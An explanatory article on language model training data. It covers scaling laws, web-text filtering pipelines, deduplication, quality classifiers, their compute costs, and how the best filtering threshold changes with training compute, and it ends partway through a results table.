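# Data Filtering and Synthetic Data in Language Model Training: Methods, Costs and Scaling

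## How language models are trained and where data choices enter

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Their developers shape this collection mainly by filtering data and adding synthetic data. Filtering means removing documents that developers expect to teach the model little or to teach it something harmful. Synthetic data is text that another model has written or rewritten.

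Training runs keep growing while the supply of good human-written text is limited, so developers filter the text they have to get more out of it, or generate synthetic text to add to it. The training text also shapes how the finished model behaves, such as what dangerous knowledge it can pass on or how it answers a hostile question. Decisions about data therefore often affect safety, whether or not the developer intends them to.

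### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before training, software splits text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 22.9 billion tokens from 16.2 billion words of web text. A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Models usually have billions of them.

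Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. The loss cannot reach zero because text is not perfectly predictable.

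### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI released the data and code behind every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, so they are a good example to follow from beginning to end. The figures come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and the one where filtering removes the most text. The Olmo 3 models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining documents for quality. The developers kept question-and-answer sets and similar "task" data out of this stage. Even after they used a model to generate more, there was too little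 of it to matter among trillions of tokens, and it tended to distort the tests they used to compare other data. However, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent models whose pretraining included hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

Midtraining continues the same text prediction on a smaller and more selective dataset. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly comes from an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. In practice it means a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, in which developers mix specialised material such as code and mathematics with general text. Synthetic data is prominent in this phase. In Olmo 3's midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, sources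 labelled "synthetic" supply about 58 billion tokens of maths problems, Python code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning.

The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 after training on those 100 billion tokens, which added less than 2% to its training text. Further training on almost any text would bring some gain, so Ettinger and colleagues compared each candidate dataset with a control run on web text alone. Another stage of 50 to 100 billion tokens then taught the models to handle long documents.

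Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example prompts paired with good responses. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as better. The developer can train a separate reward model on those judgements and use its scores to train the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In reinforcement learning more generally, the model produces answers and is trained using a score for each one. Many of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning tasks have answers that a program can check.

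Developers filter these smaller datasets too, for example to remove test questions or text under restrictive licences. Models also write much of the content, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples include long synthetic reasoning traces. Post-training still takes much less time and compute than base training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, it took about 9 of 56 days, and base training as a whole used over 90% of the compute.

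### The classic scaling law

Developers can usually afford only one full-size run, so they need to know in advance what more parameters or more text would buy. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

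L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from learning from a finite amount of text. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit.

The published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and refitted the formula. They found that the original optimisation had stopped too early and that rounding had made the error worse. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The old values still appear, for example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

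With the corrected constants (unrounded), a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The last term is the data penalty. Training the model on 15 trillion tokens instead, about ten times as much text, cuts this penalty by a little over half, to 0.032. The other two terms do not depend on the amount of text.

These constants depend on the data used to fit them. D counts tokens regardless of their content, so a better corpus can have a different curve. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found that higher-quality data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Developers use filtering and synthetic data to try to make the average token more useful for training.

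### Compute, tokens per parameter and epochs

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, so running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4N more FLOPs per token. The total is about 6N FLOPs per token, or 6ND for a training run on D tokens.

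Kaplan and colleagues introduced the approximation, which leaves out computation that grows with the length of the passage. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of 6 and adds terms for that computation and for the vocabulary. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters as N.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities, has exactly this many parameters and training tokens. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) give a detailed count of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOPs, about 7% more than the estimate. Generating a trillion tokens of synthetic text with the finished model would take 2 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOPs, a little over 2% of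 its training compute.

With a fixed compute budget C, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the scaling law and minimizing the loss over N gives the best split. At that point αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so shifting compute between model size and data no longer helps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the resulting ratio of tokens to parameters, which is proportional to C^((α − β)/(α + β)). Because α and β are nearly equal, the ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers it by only about 16%.

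Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

The result changed how much text the field needed. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens. Under the new rule, both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. With a hundred times the compute, developers would therefore need ten times as much text, compared with about three times under the old advice.

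Most developers now go well past 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that this ratio minimises training loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs in the example would also be enough to train a model of about 229 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens, at the classic ratio. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.92 for that model and 1.93 for the one with 70 billion parameters, though both figures extrapolate far beyond the models in the original fit. The larger model would cost over three times as much to run per token for a loss only 0.01 lower. Developers therefore save on running costs by training smaller models for longer, which requires much more text. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds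 to thousands of tokens per parameter, and the figures in *ÜberWeb* for Qwen3-8B, an open model from China, work out at 4,500.

When developers run short of fresh text, they can repeat what they have. One full pass over a dataset is an epoch, and a single run can use different numbers of epochs for different sources. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 409 billion tokens of code from a pool of 137 billion, about three epochs, and 152 billion tokens of mathematical web pages from a pool of 34 billion. It also leaves out a large part of the pool of ordinary web pages. The classic scaling law doesn't account for repetition, since it treats all D tokens as new. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) extended the law to repeated text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) extended it to paraphrases and found that a repeated or paraphrased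 token is generally worth less than a fresh one.

### A short history of training corpora

Early models such as GPT and BERT, in 2018 and 2019, were trained on small curated collections, chiefly Wikipedia and a set of books called BookCorpus. OpenAI then built WebText from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. C4 and The Pile, both from 2020, contained hundreds of gigabytes of text, and FineWeb and DCLM, from 2024, contained trillions of tokens. According to Niklaus and colleagues, these corpora by then covered most of the web that a crawler can reach. With little more to collect, developers focused on selection, using classifiers to pick out educational pages. Most recently, they have turned to rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing pages in another style or format. Developers rephrased two trillion tokens for one such corpus, Nemotron-CC.

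### Filtering for capability and filtering for safety

Most of that history concerns capability. Developers use quality filters to remove text they expect to teach the model little, and safety filters to remove text they expect to teach it dangerous knowledge or bad behaviour. One filter can't easily do both jobs, because harmful text is often high in quality. For example, a clear, accurate chapter on how a virus spreads would score well on a classifier for educational value, but a safety filter might need to remove it.

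Some filtering mistakes also matter more than others. If a quality filter removes some good pages, the developer loses a little training text and can loosen the threshold. Apertus's developers tightened theirs during training, going from the best 33% of pages in many languages to the best 10%. With a safety filter, missing targeted text may matter more than removing good text. Its developers care about recall (the share of targeted text the filter catches) and will often accept lower precision (the share of removed text that was correctly targeted). How much precision they can give up depends on how much useful text they lose.

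Apertus had a separate filter for toxic text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained classifiers for nine languages on examples of prejudice and violence, and removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores. A fixed share is simple to apply, but it removes the same proportion from a language with little toxic text as from one with a lot. They exempted educational web pages, code and mathematics, reasoning that earlier selection had already dealt with them. This is reasonable for abuse, which rarely appears in good tutorials, but a filter for dangerous technical knowledge with the same exemptions would leave the most likely sources unchecked.

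*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that developers who use safety filters may have to choose between a model that produces less toxic text and one that is better at recognising it. Later fine-tuning reduced the effects of such choices but did not remove them, which is a reason to select pretraining data carefully even when a long post-training stage follows.

Filtering is only one of the steps a developer takes to make a model behave as intended. Together, these steps make up the model's alignment protocol. The protocol for Apertus includes the toxicity filter, a written charter of values, preference tuning with separate treatment for controversial topics, standing instructions for the chatbot, and tests for harmful answers.

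## How web text is filtered and what it costs

Most of the web text in open training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved snapshots of the web since 2007. Much of the archive is menus, shop listings, spam and duplicate pages, which are of little use for training. Developers run it through a pipeline, a series of steps that each remove or label some pages, and often keep only one or two per cent of the text.

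The pipeline behind Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 corpus, is unusually well documented. Ettinger and colleagues report what share of pages each rule removed and how long each rule took. They borrowed most of the design from DCLM and some from FineWeb. A page about pruning apple trees on a gardening site can illustrate how the pipeline works.

### Extracting the text

Common Crawl stores each page as raw HTML, with its menus, adverts and code, and also offers a plain-text version. The plain text is easier to use but keeps a lot of menu text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared it with the output of Resiliparse and Trafilatura, two programs that extract the main text from the HTML. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version and scored it on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 20.7 with Common Crawl's plain text, 24.1 with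 Resiliparse and 24.5 with Trafilatura. Li and colleagues chose Resiliparse for DCLM because it runs eight times faster than Trafilatura, and Olmo 3's developers also chose Resiliparse.

The choice of extraction program also affects how much good text there is to select from. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a corpus from the chip company Nvidia, reports that another program, jusText, yielded 28.6% more high-quality tokens from the same snapshots. Later steps can undo such a gain. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracted text better than DCLM's but lost most of that advantage because its strict rules then removed so much text.

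### Rules and language identification

Next come heuristic rules, simple tests that need no understanding of the text. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report these results:

| Step | Share of all pages removed | Share of processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked words in the web address | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Page too short or too long | 40.4% | 8.0% |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | 22.1% | 4.1% |
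| Too much internal repetition | 12.5% | 31.4% |
| Boilerplate lines | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Not English | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Suspicious sentences | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Scoring by quality classifiers | 0% | 24.6% |

The page on apple trees would probably pass, though it might lose a line such as "read more...". The language step uses fastText, a very small classifier. It looks up a learned vector for each word or short word sequence, averages the vectors and applies a linear formula to the result. Olmo 3's developers dropped pages that fastText gave less than a 0.65 probability of being English. The last rules flag sentences with, for example, many capitalised words, and remove a page if at least a fifth of its sentences are flagged.

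Rules like these also remove good text. According to *Nemotron-CC*, a standard set of them removed 18.1% of the tokens that a quality classifier rated highly. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested the rules from the older C4 corpus one at a time. Deleting every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark gave the biggest single gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other C4 rules together did better and removed only about 7%.

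*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much text different filters keep from a random Common Crawl sample of about 670 million tokens. Applied separately, an English filter kept 28.2% of the tokens, a repetition filter kept 45.3%, and a filter requiring at least two occurrences of common English words, such as "the" or "with", kept 50.4%. The full set of rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, includes all three filters and kept 13%. The pipeline for the DCLM-Baseline corpus adds deduplication and a quality classifier, and it kept 2.1%.

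If the three filters acted independently, together they would keep only 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504, or 6.4%, of pages. RefinedWeb keeps twice that even after applying further rules, so the filters must reject the same pages more often than independent filters would. This overlap probably also explains why the English filter removed so few pages for Olmo 3, since earlier rules had already discarded most pages in other languages. How much a filter removes therefore depends heavily on its place in the pipeline.

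### Removing duplicates

The same page can appear many times in the archive because the crawler returns to it or other sites copy it. Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates in three passes. In the first, they computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of each page's text and kept one page per hash. This removed 67% of the remaining pages and left 12.8 billion.

They then used a method called MinHash to find near-copies, such as the same article under a different site header. MinHash treats a page as the set of all its five-token sequences, applies many hash functions to the set, and keeps the smallest value that each function produces. The chance that two pages share a given smallest value equals their similarity s, which is the number of sequences they have in common divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two pages together. The developers arranged the values in 26 groups of 11 and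 flagged two pages as possible duplicates if all 11 values matched in at least one group. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − s^11)^26

which is about 90% for pages with a similarity of 0.8 but only 9% at 0.6. After a stricter check of the flagged pages, they kept the most recent copy of each. This pass removed another 23% of pages. The final pass deleted long passages that recurred across the corpus, such as standard footers, and cut 14% of the remaining text.

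Removing every copy can make a corpus worse. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots, they cut about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but the models they trained on the result barely improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed and contained more adverts and lists of keywords. They instead removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens.

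Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that pages with many copies tend to be slightly better, so removing copies discards some information about quality. They removed nearly all copies anyway and later repeated the pages that their quality classifier scored highly.

### How a small classifier learns from a large model

Simple rules can't distinguish a good explanation of pruning from a bad one. A large language model often can, but running it on every page would cost too much. Developers therefore use the large model to label a sample of pages, train a small classifier to predict those labels, and run only the classifier on the whole pool. This is a form of distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one.

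FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, is the best-known example. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes how it was made. Llama-3-70B scored sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller classifier, with 110 million parameters, learned to reproduce the scores. The filter cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Other developers filter directly with language models. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) has two filters fine-tuned from Qwen models and a separate classifier for prohibited content.

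Olmo 3's developers wanted to sort pages into 24 topics. To save money, they replaced an existing 140-million-parameter classifier with a fastText one, trained on the original labels from a Llama model and about 507,000 new ones from two OpenAI models. It chose the right topic for 76% of 20,000 test pages. Its recall for adult content was only 57.5%, which may be acceptable for balancing topics but would be poor for a safety filter.

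A quality classifier can also learn from existing examples, without a large model to label them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, described a classifier trained to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from ordinary web pages. For DCLM, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages. The other half served as examples of good text and came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

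DCLM's fastText classifier beat every more compute-intensive method tested. Models trained on its selection scored 30.2, compared with 28.6 when a language model judged whether each page was helpful and 27.5 with no quality filter. A better judge or prompt might have narrowed the gap. The choice of good examples for training the classifier made a bigger difference. In tests with larger models, using the instructions and Reddit posts as examples led to a score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 for a mix like GPT-3's and 35.7 for Wikipedia alone. Olmo 3's developers kept DCLM's examples and added two collections of chatbot conversations.

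### What "quality" means

In practice, a high-quality page is one that resembles the chosen examples or that the labelling model would score highly. *Dolma* (2024), on an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, notes that the common term "quality filter" describes such filtering poorly. FineWeb-Edu's scores reflect how a Llama model interpreted criteria written by FineWeb-Edu's developers. DCLM's scores reflect the taste of Reddit voters and of whoever compiled the instruction data. Benchmarks also influence which pages count as high quality, since developers usually keep the classifier whose selection gives the best test results. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality helped little in finding text that improves models.

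Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much the scores depend on style. They told a large model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the format of Wikipedia articles without changing the information. All three classifiers they tried gave the rewritten pages higher scores, and FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With a cut-off of 3, about 5 to 7% of pages passed only after the rewrite. Some of these pages may have become clearer, so not every new pass was necessarily a mistake. But someone could use the same method to get bad or malicious text into a corpus.

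The labels from Llama 3.1 70B were also higher than human ratings, by an average of 0.77 points on 100 pages that people rated using the same criteria. The scores of these pages had changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier also favours some subjects, and science pages are among the highest scorers. A single cut-off for the whole web therefore changes the balance of topics as well as the quality. Olmo 3 avoids this by ranking pages only against others on the same topic. A page on apple trees is ranked against other pages about homes and hobbies rather than against physics lectures.

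### Mixing

The remaining decision is how much of each kind of text to use. Ai2's *Olmix* (2026) calls this one of the messiest parts of building a language model, because there is no universal formula. Olmo 3's developers trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mix of sources or topics. They fitted formulas that predicted test results from the proportions, then searched for the mix with the best predicted result. The resulting mix of web pages had a much larger share of science and software than the web does.

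These experiments take little compute. The developers' rule of thumb was to train five small models per category, or 120 for the 24 topics. By the 6ND rule, training 120 such models takes about 6.5 × 10^19 FLOPs, less than 0.01% of the compute for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

Within each topic, the developers divided pages into 20 quality bands. They discarded the bottom 40% of the text and repeated the better bands more often, using the top 5% up to seven times. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, this worked better than keeping only the top 5, 10, 30 or 50%. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion different web pages, about 1.2% of the original number.

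### What filtering costs

A classifier with n parameters takes about 2nP FLOPs to read a pool of P tokens, compared with 6ND for the training run. The cost of the classifier as a share of the training run is therefore

2nP / (6ND) = nP / (3ND)

The following figures are illustrative calculations for training a model with 100 billion parameters:

| Model that reads the pool | Pool the same size as the training text (P = D) | Pool 50 times as large (P = 50D) |
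|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 224 million parameters | 0.075% | 3.7% |
| Judge with 70 billion parameters | 23% | Nearly 12 times the training run |

A pool 50 times as large is realistic, since a pipeline that keeps 2.1% of the text, like DCLM's in the test by Mohri and colleagues, starts with about 48 times as much as it keeps. By the same formula, filtering with a given classifier takes a smaller share of the total compute as the trained model grows. For a model of 1 billion parameters, running the small classifier on the larger pool would take nearly four times as much compute as training.

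For Olmo 3, a 70-billion-parameter judge would have needed about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOPs just to read the 8.14 trillion web tokens left after deduplication, slightly more than it took to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model. The 140-million-parameter topic classifier would have needed only about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining. FastText needs even less, and an estimate based on its parameter count is too high, because most of its parameters sit in a lookup table and each word uses only a few of them. Labelling every token separately can also take relatively little compute. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that their safety classifiers used a small fraction of pretraining compute.

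Olmo 3's developers spent about $11,300 on rule-based filtering, language identification and quality scoring. That is about 0.4% of the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter model, which was about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The $11,300 excludes text extraction, deduplication and the mixing experiments.

Choosing filters can cost far more than running them. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models to design FineWeb, using an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours. At the same $2 an hour, that is $160,000, about 14 times what Olmo 3 spent on running its filters. Testing filters on small models can reduce this cost. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data and found that results from models with about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 7 billion. The ranking may still differ in much larger runs, and Mohri and colleagues found that with enough compute,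 it can be best not to filter at all.

### Cascades and reuse

Developers reduce the compute needed for filtering by using a cascade, in which the filters that need the least compute run first and leave less text for the others. In the example with the larger pool, suppose that simple rules first cut the text to 13% of its original size, as RefinedWeb's do. The 224-million-parameter classifier would then use about 0.5% as much compute as the training run, instead of 3.7%. If it passed only the hardest cases, say 0.1% of the original pool, to the 70-billion-parameter judge, the judge would add about 1.2%.

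Olmo 3's pipeline works similarly. The length rule removed 40% of pages in 8% of the processing time. The quality classifiers scored only the roughly 15% of pages left after the rules, but took a quarter of the time. At the same speed per page, scoring every page would have taken about 1.6 times as long as the whole procedure did. Exact deduplication also saves time, because a simple fingerprint finds identical pages much faster than MinHash would.

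*CORTEX* (2026) describes a cascade for language identification. A very fast filter discards pages that are obviously in the wrong language, fastText checks the rest, and the quality model later gives low scores to any wrong-language pages that remain. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a pipeline for a Turkish model that runs the language check, rules and quality classifier in a single pass over the data.

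Later steps in a cascade can't correct all the mistakes of earlier ones. If a crude rule throws out the page on apple trees, a better classifier can't recover it. If the first step of a safety filter clears a harmful page, that page never reaches the judge, so the cascade's recall can be no higher than that of its first step.

Several training runs can also share the same labels. If labeling takes 3.7% as much compute as one run, and ten equal runs share the labels, each run's share is 0.37%. Common Crawl now offers quality labels for every page in some of its crawls. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) used these labels to study which sites are worth visiting. Nvidia has also reused the Nemotron-CC classifiers. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia applied the same recipe to three newer snapshots and trained on the top three quality levels.

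Other developers can use the published scores without running a classifier. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists 553 billion tokens from the top level of the original Nemotron-CC, used three times, and 504 billion from the next level, used once. The developers left out 2 trillion tokens of medium quality. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found the bias towards Wikipedia's style in two of the Nemotron-CC classifiers, so reusing the scores probably spreads that bias to the training text of every model that relies on them.

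## How the best quality filter changes with training compute

Developers of open corpora have chosen very different cut-offs. Olmo 3's developers dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of pages in each topic, FineWeb-Edu's dropped about 90% of an already filtered corpus, and DCLM's dropped about 98% of the crawl over their whole pipeline. The best cut-off depends on how much compute the developer has.

### Better text or more text

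A strict filter leaves better text but less of it. In a short training run the smaller amount doesn't matter, because the model never reaches the end of the filtered text. In a longer run the developer has to repeat the text, and the model learns less from each repetition. Eventually, the model learns more from a mediocre page it has never seen than from an excellent one it has seen many times. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a model with a trillion parameters, trained at the classic 20 tokens per parameter, would need more than five epochs of it.

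The idea that the best filter depends on training compute comes from research on image models. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. They compared training on the whole pool with training on the 10% that passed the filter used to build LAION, a popular public dataset. After 128 million training examples, or about ten passes through the filtered data, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tests by 7.5%. After about 450 million examples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool was better. By then, the filtered pairs had been repeated about 35 times each, and those in the full pool only three or four times.

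They modelled the loss of value with a half-life. The error after n examples is

y = a·n^b + d

where d is the error that remains however long training lasts, and a more negative b means a faster fall. For an example that the model has already seen k times, they replace b with

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the half-life, measured in repetitions. For the best-scoring tenth of the pool, b started at −0.18, and for the fourth tenth it started at −0.10. After four epochs, another pass over the best tenth was worth less than a first pass over the fourth, which implies a half-life of around four epochs. By their fits for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, keeping the top 10% was best for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

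CLIP developers often train for 30 to 40 epochs, far more than is usual for language models, so the general pattern transfers but the exact numbers don't. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier results showing that language models can repeat text for up to about four epochs with almost no harm, and that further repetition brings meaningful gains until about 16 epochs and none after about 40. *InfoLaw* (2026) includes the declining value of repetition in a scaling law for mixed-quality text, in which the value of good text falls towards that of fresh, poorer text as it is repeated.

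### Looser filters for larger models

Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, found that larger language models do better with looser filters even when no page is repeated during training.

Benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) selects web pages that resemble the questions in common benchmarks. An embedding model first turns over 14,000 benchmark questions and 10 million sample pages into vectors. BETR then ranks the pages by their similarity to each question and scores each page by its best rank. A fastText classifier learns to predict which pages score in the top 10%, and the developer runs it on the whole pool. To limit contamination from test questions, the researchers used questions from the benchmarks' training sets and removed pages containing test questions from one of their two pools.

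The BETR paper trained over 500 models with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPs each and fitted scaling curves for each dataset. Overall, models trained on BETR's selection needed 2.1 times less compute than those trained on DCLM-Baseline to reach the same accuracy. This compute multiplier was 1.8 on a pool filtered with RefinedWeb's rules and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. Compared with using either whole pool, it was 4.7.

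These figures apply to the ten tests BETR targeted, and they vary a lot between tests. On Nemotron-CC, the multiplier over the whole pool was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests everyday language understanding. On 39 other tests, a model trained on BETR's selection scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for one trained on DCLM-Baseline, so some of the gain came from specialising in the chosen tests. When Mizrahi and colleagues targeted the 39 tests instead, their models still matched or beat DCLM-Baseline on the original ten.

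They then varied how much of Nemotron-CC they kept. Keeping the top 3% was best below 10^21 FLOPs, the top 10% at around 10^22, and the top 30% beyond 10^23. They fitted a formula for the best percentage to keep with C FLOPs of training compute:

F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

Ten thousand times as much compute therefore raises the best share tenfold. Extrapolated, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, but this isn't good evidence that developers should stop filtering there. Keeping 100% would mean using all of Nemotron-CC, which its developers had already cleaned and deduplicated, rather than the raw web. The fits also came from runs of only up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, and Mizrahi and colleagues note that another kind of curve might fit better near 100%.

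The formula also assumes that the developer makes the model larger as compute grows. The best filter loosened much more gradually when the model's size was fixed and it was trained for longer, as developers often do. However, the analysis assumed an unlimited supply of text. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, so having to repeat it in a real run would be another reason to loosen the filter.

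### How filtering changes the scaling curve

In the classic scaling law, the data penalty is B/D^β. If filtering only lowered the coefficient B, it would cut the penalty by the same proportion at every scale, so the better dataset would stay ahead. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering and rewriting also change the exponents. Its results come from over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, trained on 23 versions of Common Crawl text, 14 of them filtered and nine containing synthetic text.

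Curves with different exponents can cross. Suppose one dataset has a penalty of 100/D^0.23 and another has 500/D^0.30. The first is better below about 10 billion tokens and the second is better above that. Such crossings were common because datasets with higher exponents also tended to have higher coefficients. Developers who choose filters by testing small models may therefore choose the wrong one for a larger model, although Li and colleagues found that rankings mostly held between about 400 million and 7 billion parameters.

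*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam and Chen, 2025) proposed a simpler law with a single number for data quality, and tested it by adding noise to training text. A single number may work for noise, but the best filter changes with training compute, which suggests that one number can't describe real filters well.

Ardalani and colleagues also estimated the best number of tokens per parameter for each dataset. At the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, the estimates differed by a factor of up to 182. This figure is doubtful because their largest models used thousands of times less compute. Their fits for five filtered datasets also put the loss of an ideal predictor between 0.05 and 0.50, compared with 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla fit, and real text is unlikely to be that predictable. The same fits imply that removing exact copies, which were 17% of the text, would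 reduce the compute needed a hundredfold, but Penedo and colleagues found that deduplication had only modest effects. The finding that rankings change with scale is more reliable than these extrapolations.

### Training with no filter

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They judged each dataset by the lowest loss that any model trained on it could reach, however much compute that took. Training on all of Common Crawl would have taken far too much compute, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token version and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them for many epochs.

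On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions: the English, repetition and common-word filters, the full RefinedWeb rules, and DCLM-Baseline. They measured the average loss on three collections of fairly clean text: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of synthetic textbooks and articles. Testing on clean text should, if anything, favour filtering.

For the 15-million-parameter model, unfiltered text did worse than the four looser filters and showed no sign of catching up. For models with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text beat all five filters after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

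DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage on the smallest sample, because 2.1% of that sample is only about 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore tried a version with 100 million tokens, but it still did worse than the unfiltered text and the looser filters.

For larger samples, they compared unfiltered text only with the RefinedWeb rules. These are the approximate crossing points for the 1-billion-parameter model, with the last two columns calculated from their figures:

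| Unfiltered sample | Epochs before unfiltered text wins | Total training tokens | Tokens left by RefinedWeb, per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 0.09 |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 0.26 |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 1.3 |

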